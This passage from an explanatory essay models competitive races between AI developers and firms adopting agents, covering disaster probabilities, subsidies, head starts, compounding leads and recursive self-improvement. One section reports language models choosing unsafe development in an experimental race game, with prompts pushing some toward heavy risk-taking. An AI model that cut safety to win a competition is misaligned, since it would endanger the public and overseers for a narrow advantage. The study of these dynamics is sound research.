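Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more about each other. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

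| Teams, enmity and µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader always wins, but the smaller its lead, the fewer precautions it can take without letting the second team overtake it.

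Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to it, while losing would be worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so it would take the risk. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, winning and losing would both be worth 0.3 to the second team, so it would have no reason to take the risk. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

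Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

The result about information depends on the form of the contest. In this model the highest score always wins, so when two teams know they are nearly tied, a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. In a Tullock contest the second team has some chance of winning without the cut, so the cut is less valuable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that a 2022 version of the paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk. The exception was a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory, which is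 close to the contest Armstrong and colleagues assume. Their warning about information is therefore a poor guide to markets where a slightly better product wins only a few more customers.

The winner's prize is also fixed at 1 in *Racing to the Precipice*, and enmity determines how much of that value the losers miss out on. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows what happens if developers can change how the prize is divided. Under a windfall clause, the winner gives a promised share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Losers value some of what those causes achieve, so losing the race is less bad for them.

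Suppose enmity is 1, the winner gives away half the prize, and firms consider the donation to good causes 40% as bad as a disaster. The clause then has the same effect as cutting enmity from 1 to 0.625. With two firms, public capabilities and µ = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 49%. The clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed it, so no firm has to give up its winnings alone. But the calculation assumes that the winner can divide the prize and will still hand over the promised share after winning. Profits might meet those conditions more easily than military power.

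### Unequal firms and the price of computing power

Firms in *Racing to the Precipice* draw their capabilities from the same range and cannot buy more. In Jensen and colleagues' model, firms can buy computing power, which they divide between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all firms, which is a Tullock contest with decisiveness m = 1. But performance grows more slowly than computing power. In one example it grows with the square root, so doubling the computing power multiplies performance by only about 1.4, and the contest's decisiveness measured in computing power is 0.5.

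In the model, spending on safety improves it, but safety may get harder to achieve as performance rises. This is the model's version of the "safety tax", the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one. The parameter θ sets the size of this tax, with a 1% rise in performance lowering the odds of avoiding disaster by about θ%. A disaster destroys the prize and imposes a further loss on every firm.

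If the firms are identical, making computing power more expensive improves safety only when the safety tax, θ, is high enough. Suppose performance and safety both grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. If θ is 2, a firm that doubles the computing power it uses for both multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 0.71. If those odds were 9 to 1, its chance of avoiding disaster would fall from 90% to 86%, so cheap computing power is dangerous in this case. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling would raise the chance to about 91%, and a higher price would do harm. The dividing line in this example is θ = 1.

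A stronger firm needs a larger premium before it gains from defecting. If Alder is k times as strong as Birch while both restrain themselves, and m = 1, Alder gains from defecting when 1 + a exceeds 1/(s − k(1 − s)). With s = 0.8, a firm twice as strong as its rival needs a premium of 150%, compared with 67% for equal firms and 43% for a firm half as strong. A firm that already has 80% of the market has no reason to defect at any premium, because defecting would give it at most an 80% chance of holding the whole market, which is worth no more in expectation than its present share.

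Subsidizing the leading firm, or the more careful one, may make disaster more or less likely, depending partly on the size of the subsidy and the safety tax. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single firm can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured firm can spend freely on safety. Smaller subsidies can make disaster more likely. When the safety tax is low and every firm can cause a disaster, helping the more productive firm widens its lead and pushes the weaker one to cut corners. When the tax is higher, helping the more productive firm is better than helping its rival, since it relieves the pressure on the firm more likely to win. When the tax is very high, no subsidy is best in the paper's main example.

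Subsidising the more careful firm is just as uncertain. If a firm is careful because it expects a disaster to harm it more, a subsidy can lead its less careful rival to take greater risks to keep up. Under many of the values that Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidising the less careful firm was safer, because that firm then felt less pressure to compete and the careful firm sacrificed little safety in response. So subsidising Alder for keeping its clerks might reduce Birch's oversight by more than it protects Alder's.

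Jensen and colleagues couldn't derive most of these results algebraically. They solved the model by computer for many combinations of values, accepted a claim when it held in all of them, and describe these claims as robust observations rather than strict mathematical results. They note that the result about very large subsidies depends on a fixed prize. If better performance is valuable in itself, a firm without serious rivals may still pursue performance instead of turning to safety.

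### A growing prize and other kinds of contest

The threshold premium is just as sensitive to the assumption of a fixed prize. If deployment makes the prize G times as large, the 2s in the formula becomes 2sG. With two equal firms, s = 0.8 and m = 1, a 10% larger prize lowers the threshold from 67% to 32%. A 25% larger prize lowers it to zero, because half of the larger prize with an 80% chance of survival is worth as much as half of the original for certain. Agents that create new business may therefore end restraint even if they give no firm much advantage over its rivals.

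A firm may also benefit from waiting, which would make it less likely to abandon restraint. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments. If Alder can watch Birch's agents make mistakes for a year and then deploy a safer version, it needs a larger advantage to go first.

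A Tullock contest also assumes that only the ratio of strengths matters, so Birch's 15 files an hour against Alder's 12 is equivalent to 150 against 120. In a difference contest, the absolute gap matters instead. Suppose each extra file an hour multiplies a firm's odds of winning a client by 1.1. A lead of three files gives Birch odds of about 1.3 to 1, which is below the 1.67 to 1 needed for defection with two firms and s = 0.8. If both firms become ten times as fast, the lead grows to 30 files and the odds to about 17 to 1. The premium is still 25%, but the odds are now high enough for Birch to defect. A difference contest fits best where customers notice absolute gaps, or where a developer wins by arriving some months earlier.

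It is hard to infer from firms' behavior how strongly a contest rewards a lead. Gan assumes that developers race at a certain speed and calculates how strongly the contest must reward a lead to produce that speed. But the calculation can recover only the product of that sensitivity and the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. A contest that strongly rewards a lead but offers a modest prize can therefore produce the same speed as one that rewards a lead less but offers a much larger prize.

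## Head starts, and what one developer achieves by slowing alone

A Tullock contest compares firms' strengths at a single moment. But Alder might keep its clerks this year and adopt agents next year, so its owners also need to know what a year's delay would cost. If Birch's early customers stay with it after Alder catches up, Alder will keep losing business after the delay ends.

### What arriving first secures

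By entering the market early, Birch could gain what economists call a first-mover advantage. Clients who have connected their bank accounts to its software may not want to repeat the work for Alder. A year of unsupervised processing gives Birch a record of mistakes that it can use to improve the software, which may widen its lead. Banks may adapt their systems to Birch's file formats, and investors may offer it money on better terms.

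Followers catch up cheaply when copying costs less than inventing and customers can switch easily. Alder rents the same AI model as Birch, so it could adopt agents within weeks of deciding to. A developer that builds its own models has to do more of the research itself, so a delay may set it back further.

*Order of Market Entry* (Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban, 1995), a review of research on consumer products and medicines, measures the advantage of entering a market first. For packaged consumer goods and prescription anti-ulcer drugs, an entrant's market share was roughly the pioneer's share divided by the square root of the entrant's place in the order of entry. The second entrant therefore had about 71% of the pioneer's share and the third about 58%. The pioneer's advantage slowly declined in mature markets.

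In a market of two firms, this rule gives the pioneer a 59% share. If it applied to bookkeeping agents, and Alder followed Birch after a delay, Birch would do better by going first than under joint restraint only if the firms had at least an 85% chance of surviving both deployments. Nobody has shown that AI agents follow the same rule as anti-ulcer drugs, but a head start of this size would not by itself force a cautious firm to defect.

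The advantage may also be smaller than such studies suggest, because pioneers that fail tend to drop out of the data. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, including brands that had disappeared. Almost half of the pioneers failed. Early market leaders, which entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, did much better in the long run. VanderWerf and Mahon (1997) found in a meta-analysis that tests were much more likely to detect a first-mover advantage if they measured market share, but Alder's owners presumably care more about profit and survival.

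### The price of a month's delay

Gan calculates what the developers of the most advanced AI would lose by delaying. In the model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

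A lab that halves the share it spends on capability research, from 50% to 25%, arrives in about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is small because computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each stage.

Delay gives safety research more time, and in the model an extra year of research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. But delay also means living longer with systems that are already dangerous. Gan measures the net effect in cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger from each month. A hazard of 1% a month for a year comes to 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all three.

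The labs also compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^k, where k is the sensitivity of the contest. Gan sets k at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, versus 33% if all three are level. Only the gaps between labs matter in this kind of contest, called a difference contest, so nobody's odds change if every lab speeds up by a month.

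A lab that loses the contest still keeps some value. The prize makes up a share q of the industry's total value, which Gan sets at one half. With three labs, the prize is then worth three times what each lab keeps anyway. (Gan writes κ and π for the quantities called k and q here.)

Suppose N labs are moving at the same speed and one of them considers arriving a month later. The delay reduces the value of its payoff by r, the monthly discount rate, because the money arrives later. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize, which was 1/N, by k × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). With three labs, that is a drop of about 1.7 percentage points. If the prize is three times as large as the value the lab keeps whether or not it wins, this drop reduces the lab's total expected value by 2.5%. In general, this loss is k(N − 1)q/N.

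In return, the lab reduces the hazard from its own research, which is only 1/N of the industry's total. If V is the hazard that the industry would avoid if every lab delayed by a month, one lab avoids V/N by delaying alone. It accepts the delay if

V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)q/N, which is the same as V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)q.

With three labs and r at 0.25%, the hurdle for a lab that delays alone is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, all the labs arrive a month later. Their odds of winning stay the same and they count the whole reduction in hazard, so they accept the delay if V is at least r, or 0.25%. The three labs would therefore readily accept a one-month delay together if it lowered cumulative hazard by 0.05, but none of them would accept it alone.

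The gap between the two hurdles leads to very different speeds:

| | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

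In Gan's main version of the model, the race is faster with more labs. Going from two labs to four raises the hurdle from 5.0% to 10.6% a month, and raises the share of computing power used for research from 11% to 95%, which is everything left after safety.

### When one lab slows alone

Gan finds that if one of the three labs cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the level it would keep under the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the common rule would achieve. If one lab makes a milder cut, to 10%, the risk falls only to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so.

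Most of the benefit comes from the restrained lab's own research. By the model's formulas, the risk would fall to about 61% even if the rivals carried on at full speed. Their reaction lowers it by only four more points. In the model, they slow down because each now has about a one-in-two chance of winning the prize, up from one in three. That gives them more to lose in a catastrophe, relative to what they could gain by going faster.

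Rivals need not react this way. Gan finds that when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large relative to what each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is small. The values in the main example fall exactly at the boundary between these cases, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others.

Under the formulas, the restrained lab arrives about 49 months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. But its expected payoff falls by only about a fifth, because its chance of surviving to collect anything rises from 25% to 43%. Each rival's expected payoff roughly doubles. Under the common rule, every lab's payoff would more than triple. The restrained lab therefore takes a loss to produce a safety gain that mostly benefits its competitors, although the loss is much smaller than its lost market position suggests.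 Real investors might not accept even that loss, and a lab that arrived four years late might not keep its remaining value.

The 27% figure depends partly on how one measures risk. One lab slowing alone achieves about 40% of the common rule's reduction in cumulative hazard. But when the danger is very high, the first reductions in hazard lower the probability of catastrophe less than later ones do.

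A more important assumption is that each of the three labs creates a third of the hazard when they all move at the same speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's progress creates danger. A lagging firm that slowed down would therefore not directly reduce the danger, while a leader that slowed down would reduce it until a rival took the lead.

### How far the results depend on the inputs

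Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not an estimate of any actual lab's behavior. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reflect its judgment. Gan chose k to make racing labs spend half their computing power on research, so the model can't be used to confirm that arriving a year early multiplies a lab's odds by 2.5. The choice of k matters because halving it lowers the risk from racing to 49%, a bigger reduction than one lab achieves by almost stopping its research.

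Gan also refits the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule instead of 33 times. A common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8%. Gan reports the effect of slowing alone only for the 75% case, but the formulas imply that in the 25% case, one lab at the coordinated pace would lower the risk to about 18.5% if its rivals didn't react. That would be roughly 31% of the reduction a common rule achieves, so the limited effect of one lab's restraint doesn't depend on extreme pessimism about AI.

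The explanation for the race changes more. The labs race partly to win the prize and partly because they disregard the danger they impose on each other, which is the hazard externality. At 75%, removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if the externality remains, and 39% if it has already been removed, for an average of 65%. At 25%, the average falls to 44%, so the externality explains more of the race than the prize does.

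If the risk is below about 11.8%, no value of k can make labs choose a research share of 50%, because impatience and the externality alone would push them to go faster. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10%. The comparison is loose because those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, but it shows how much the main case depends on a high level of danger. The calibration also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months.

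Each lab in the model chooses one research share and keeps it, so it can't respond to a rival's progress, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's dynamic games can. Gan also leaves out income from customers during the takeoff, which could give a lab another reason to deploy early or to divert computing power from research. The common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff and ignores harm to everyone else, so a rule designed for the public might set a slower pace.

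Safety spending in Gan's model is fixed at 5%. When Gan raises it to 25% for every lab, the labs respond by increasing research to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. In this model, rules that improve safety work without limiting speed, such as the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, therefore leave much of the danger in place.

### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so speed would no longer help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab, so a lab considering extra research would have to weigh the full increase in hazard against the benefit of earlier arrival. This is the same trade-off that sets the pace under a common rule.

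In practice, a lab that releases its work as open source can still keep a head start by delaying publication or keeping its best research private. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who can use the published findings too, and assumes that nobody outside the three labs can cause a catastrophe with what the labs publish. The result shows why a head start drives the race, but it is weak evidence that publishing everything would make AI development safer.

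### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like the one in Han's earlier evolutionary model. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player was unsafe, it earned 2.4 points and the safe one earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player who had gone further won 100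 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only the winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out all its points from the race. The risk was proportional to the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

A single round is a deadlock, because unsafe development always pays more and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. The risk of a setback changes this over the whole race. The table shows the expected points in a race of average length if each player makes the same choice throughout:

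| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Lone unsafe player | Its safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, both players do better if both are safe. At 60% and 90%, the game in the table is a stag hunt, because a player gains nothing by being unsafe throughout against a rival that is always safe. But a player can also be unsafe just once, which is enough to beat an always-safe rival and carries a risk of at most 10% in a nine-round race. Even in the riskiest group, this raises the player's expected points from 59 to about 99. Each player is therefore tempted to abandon joint safety, although both lose if they keep trying to outrun each other.

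Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found no difference, with about 56% of choices unsafe in both groups. In the 10% group, which they added later, 64% of choices were unsafe. Participants also chose among gambles of varying risk before the race, but those choices didn't predict how they played.

The results about falling behind come from analyses the researchers had not planned. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind were more likely to take the risk. The evidence for this is thin, because the effect was barely significant and lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those further ahead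 were more likely to make another.

The evidence that players responded to each other is stronger. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This suggests that a restrained firm may struggle to stay restrained after a rival defects, but also that some rivals might return its restraint. However, the players could see each other's last move immediately, which companies often can't.

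The comparison with AI companies is limited in other ways. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. An unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas in Gan's model one lab's catastrophe ruins every lab. Losing also protected players from the setback, so when the maximum risk was high, they could do better by staying slightly behind.

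### The same race with language models

Companies may increasingly let AI systems make competitive decisions for them. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and compared their first five rounds with those of the human players. The models differed widely:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
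| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano and humans had similar averages but behaved differently. The rival's previous choice was by far the best predictor of a human's next choice, but it did little to predict GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Opus 5 almost always made unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never did when it was 90%. People barely distinguished between the higher levels of risk. They also varied much more from one another than copies of any one model did.

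In races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues found some signs that models took more risks when behind. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. When the researchers told it to act like someone who likes risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose unsafe development 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. The reversal could simply be because unsafe choices put a player in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about 85% of the time regardless of its position. Adding players had no consistent effect, and it also changed the payoffs.

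Instructions had a much larger effect than position. Changing a model's personality from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that used such a model to set its development pace could therefore determine much of the outcome by how it worded the prompt.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. Showing it the payoffs and risks of each choice raised its rate of unsafe play from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed. Without similar checks on the other models, a low rate of unsafe choices could reflect either caution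 or confusion.

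## Whether small advantages compound

In the experiments with human players and language models, a player kept every step of its lead, but being ahead didn't make its next step larger. In markets, however, rivals may reduce a lead by copying the leader, or the leader may use its extra money, data or research capacity to pull further ahead.

If agents make Birch 25% stronger than Alder and nothing else changes, Birch will still be 25% stronger in ten years, and Alder can close the gap at any time by adopting the same agents. But an advantage in growth rate compounds. If agents let Birch improve by 5% more than Alder every year, Birch will be 63% stronger after ten years and about 2.7 times as strong after twenty.

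### A rule for the gap

Let the gap be the natural logarithm of Birch's strength divided by Alder's. A gap of 0 means that the firms are equally strong, 0.10 means that Birch is about 11% stronger, and 0.69 means that it is twice as strong. From one period to the next,

next gap = f × current gap + d.

Here d is the new advantage that Birch gains in each period by using agents while Alder doesn't. The number f is how much of the existing gap carries over after imitation has reduced it and reinvestment has added to it. The table's values are illustrative and assume that the firms start equal and that d is 0.05.

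| f | Gap after 5 periods | Gap after 20 periods | Birch's strength relative to Alder's after 20 | Where the gap settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.1 times | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 1.6 times | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.7 times | Never |
| 1.1 | 0.31 | 2.86 | 17.5 times | Never |

With a constant d, the gap grows without limit only if f is at least 1. But after five periods, the gap at f = 0.9 looks much like the gap at f = 1.1, so a few years of data may not be enough to tell whether a lead is compounding.

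A gap that eventually stops growing can still end restraint. With two firms, s = 0.8 and m = 2, the threshold premium is 29%, or a gap of 0.26. A lone deployer passes this threshold in the seventh period if f = 0.9, even though its agents add only 5% per period, but never passes it if f = 0.5. This comparison assumes that the firm is patient and faces the 20% risk only once, at the start. If every period of deployment carried that risk, the cumulative risk would grow along with the lead.

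The value of f also determines whether Alder can catch up if it adopts agents late. Suppose it keeps its clerks for five periods and then adopts agents, so that d falls to zero. At f = 0.9, Birch's lead shrinks to about 4% over the next 15 periods. At f = 1.1, Birch ends up 3.6 times as strong as Alder, even though Alder has had the same agents for all 15 of those periods. A firm that believes f is above 1 has a much stronger reason to defect early, because defecting later won't close the gap.

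### Profit, experience and lock-in

A stronger firm usually earns more, so it can invest more. In a Tullock contest, a 1% lead in strength gives a firm about m% more revenue than its rival. Suppose both firms invest the same fraction of their revenue, and 1% more investment adds 0.2% to a firm's strength in the next period. If 60% of a lead would carry over without this extra investment, f equals 0.6 + 0.2m, which is 0.8 at m = 1, 1 at m = 2 and 1.6 at m = 5. A more decisive contest therefore makes an early lead more likely to compound, in addition to lowering the threshold premium.

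Outside finance can weaken this link between past success and new investment. AI companies pay for much of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue, so a company that has fallen behind can still outspend the leader if investors believe in it. But if investors prefer the leader, their money raises f.

Experience has a less lasting effect. Suppose each doubling of the number of files a firm has ever processed cuts its error rate by 20%. If Birch has processed 200,000 files without supervision and Alder's software has processed 100,000, Birch makes 20% fewer errors. After each has processed another million, Birch makes only about 3% fewer. The advantage lasts only if it keeps bringing Birch a larger share of new files. Alder's clerks also record a correction for every mistake they catch, while Birch may never notice some of its errors. And if both firms rent a model from a developer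 that learns from all its customers' records, neither gains an advantage over the other from its own experience.

Increasing returns to adoption can have more permanent effects, as the economist W. Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 paper on competing technologies. In his model, customers with different tastes arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose the clients who prefer human checking would pay £20 extra for Alder's service, but Birch's service is worth £1 more for each client it leads by, perhaps because banks support the more common file format. Once Birch leads by more than 20 clients, even those who prefer human checking choose Birch, and Alder gets no new clients.

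Chance can decide which firm reaches that point first, so the winner may not offer the better service. Common file formats and easy switching would lower f by letting Alder's clients share the benefits of Birch's popularity. The market can also stay divided if the benefit of more users levels off.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A developer whose AI helps with AI research can use each model to build the next one sooner. This feedback is the mechanism most likely to push f above 1, and bookkeeping firms lack it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when the feedback would make progress accelerate without additional staff or computing power.

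Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find and also produce more capable AI that can help find it. If making algorithms 1% better raises the output of new improvements by more than 1%, counting both effects, efficiency growth speeds up by itself.

The same condition determines whether a lead grows between two labs that have equal staff and chips and can't copy each other. If the combined effect is above 1%, the lab with better algorithms also improves faster, so the gap widens. If it is below 1%, the lab that is behind improves proportionally faster, so the gap narrows.

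To estimate the strength of this feedback, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers, whose product must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate by itself:

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.
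- Each extra ECI point raises research productivity by some percentage, which nobody has measured well. It would have to be about 15% for the product to reach 1.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the last number by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, which makes the product roughly 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which by the same arithmetic would be 2 to 4% a point.

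The estimate could also be too low. It averages over more than a year, and if the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%, above the threshold. The threshold depends on how fast algorithms are improving. The paper cites one estimate of a tenfold improvement each year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and another of 2.5-fold, which would raise it to about 18%. The calculation therefore gives some reason to think the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, but it can't rule out the opposite.

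The feedback seems to be strengthening. According to Anthropic figures in the paper, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at AI research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, though this figure started from a low base and measures use rather than results. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress began to accelerate by itself, developers with small differences in technical skill could end up with very different capabilities.

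Burtsev (2026) derives a similar condition in a different way in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. To calculate his "reproduction number", he multiplies the amount a more capable AI could raise research productivity by the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next model, then divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the potential gain is 3, half of it survives and progress gets harder at a rate of 2, the number is 0.75, and small improvements fade over successive models. If the lab raises the surviving fraction to 0.8, the number becomes 1.2, and small improvements grow.

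A lab that practises restraint by keeping people involved doesn't necessarily pass on a smaller fraction of the gain. Burtsev notes that a lab with many human reviewers can pass on most of it if they evaluate and integrate the AI's work efficiently. A highly autonomous lab can lose much of the gain if the AI's work fails its tests. Review reduces the fraction passed on when it rejects useful improvements or can't keep up with the volume of work.

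The delay between an improvement and its effect on later research limits how fast a lead can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, Burtsev's formula implies that a small lead takes at least ten months to double, however much staff and computing power the lab has. If human approval stretched the delay to a year, doubling would take at least 20 months. Extra staff and computing power speed up progress in his basic model, but they don't change whether the reproduction number is above 1.

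Labs also learn from each other, which can speed up the whole industry while narrowing the gaps between labs. Suppose each of three similar labs gets a feedback of 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.2 from each rival's. An improvement that all three share has a reproduction number of 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1, so it grows, while one lab's lead over another has a reproduction number of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so it shrinks. If the labs keep their work secret and the feedbacks are instead 1.15 and 0.05, the lead has a reproduction number of 1.15 − 0.05 = 1.1 and grows.

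Similarly, in Burtsev's simulations, the gaps between three secretive labs gradually widen, while three labs that share more of their progress reach superhuman AI about four years sooner, despite putting 20% less effort into research. The inputs are all illustrative, but the results suggest that openness would help a restrained developer keep up and would also hasten whatever danger it was trying to avoid.

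### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Even if f rises above 1, it may not stay there. AI is likely to help with some parts of research more than others, and the parts it can't improve hold back the rest, as the clerk's minute does at Alder. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If software gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip, better software can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" that stall unless AI starts to help with the remaining bottleneck.

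Computing power could become another bottleneck. Historically, many of the best new algorithms have helped mainly in very large training runs, so a lab that discovers one may need more chips before it can benefit. Experiments also use computing power, so if developers can't get more chips quickly, automated researchers will produce ideas faster than anyone can test them. A shortage would slow the leader, but it could also protect the lead if the leader already owns most of the chips.

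A temporary spurt in AI progress can leave a lasting gap. In one of Burtsev's runs, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches the level he uses for artificial general intelligence. AI still remains more advanced than it would have been without the spurt, because the later slowdown doesn't undo the earlier gains.

The need for work that can't be done on a computer can also limit how much a lead compounds. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in under ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they calculate that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast. But they expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development, where experiments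 are slow or expensive. A lead is therefore more likely to compound in software than in medicine.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that high scores on research benchmarks may not translate into faster research, partly because companies can find it difficult to fit AI into their existing work. They propose that AI companies track how researchers spend their time and how spending is divided between labour and computing power, since no single measure shows how far automation has gone.

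Most firms outside the AI industry have seen little effect so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. If that were Birch's whole advantage over Alder, d would be about 0.005 a year, and at f = 0.9 the gap would settle at less than 5%. The survey covers AI in general, and autonomous agents may have larger effects. But a lead this small and slow-growing would rarely force a cautious firm to defect.

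### An economy without agents

A state that restricts its whole economy to AI tools has more at stake than a single firm does. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma compares a "Tool World" with an "Agent World" that are identical in 2025. In both, output depends on capital, labour and technology, and technology improves through research that gets harder as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI only makes human researchers more productive, so population growth limits the supply of workers and researchers.

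In Agent World, AI agents can replace people in both production and research. The number of agents depends on how much computing equipment the economy has. Each year the economy invests part of its output in more equipment, and the price of that equipment falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its starting level. More agents produce more output, which pays for more agents. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also grow faster than the amount of equipment they run on.

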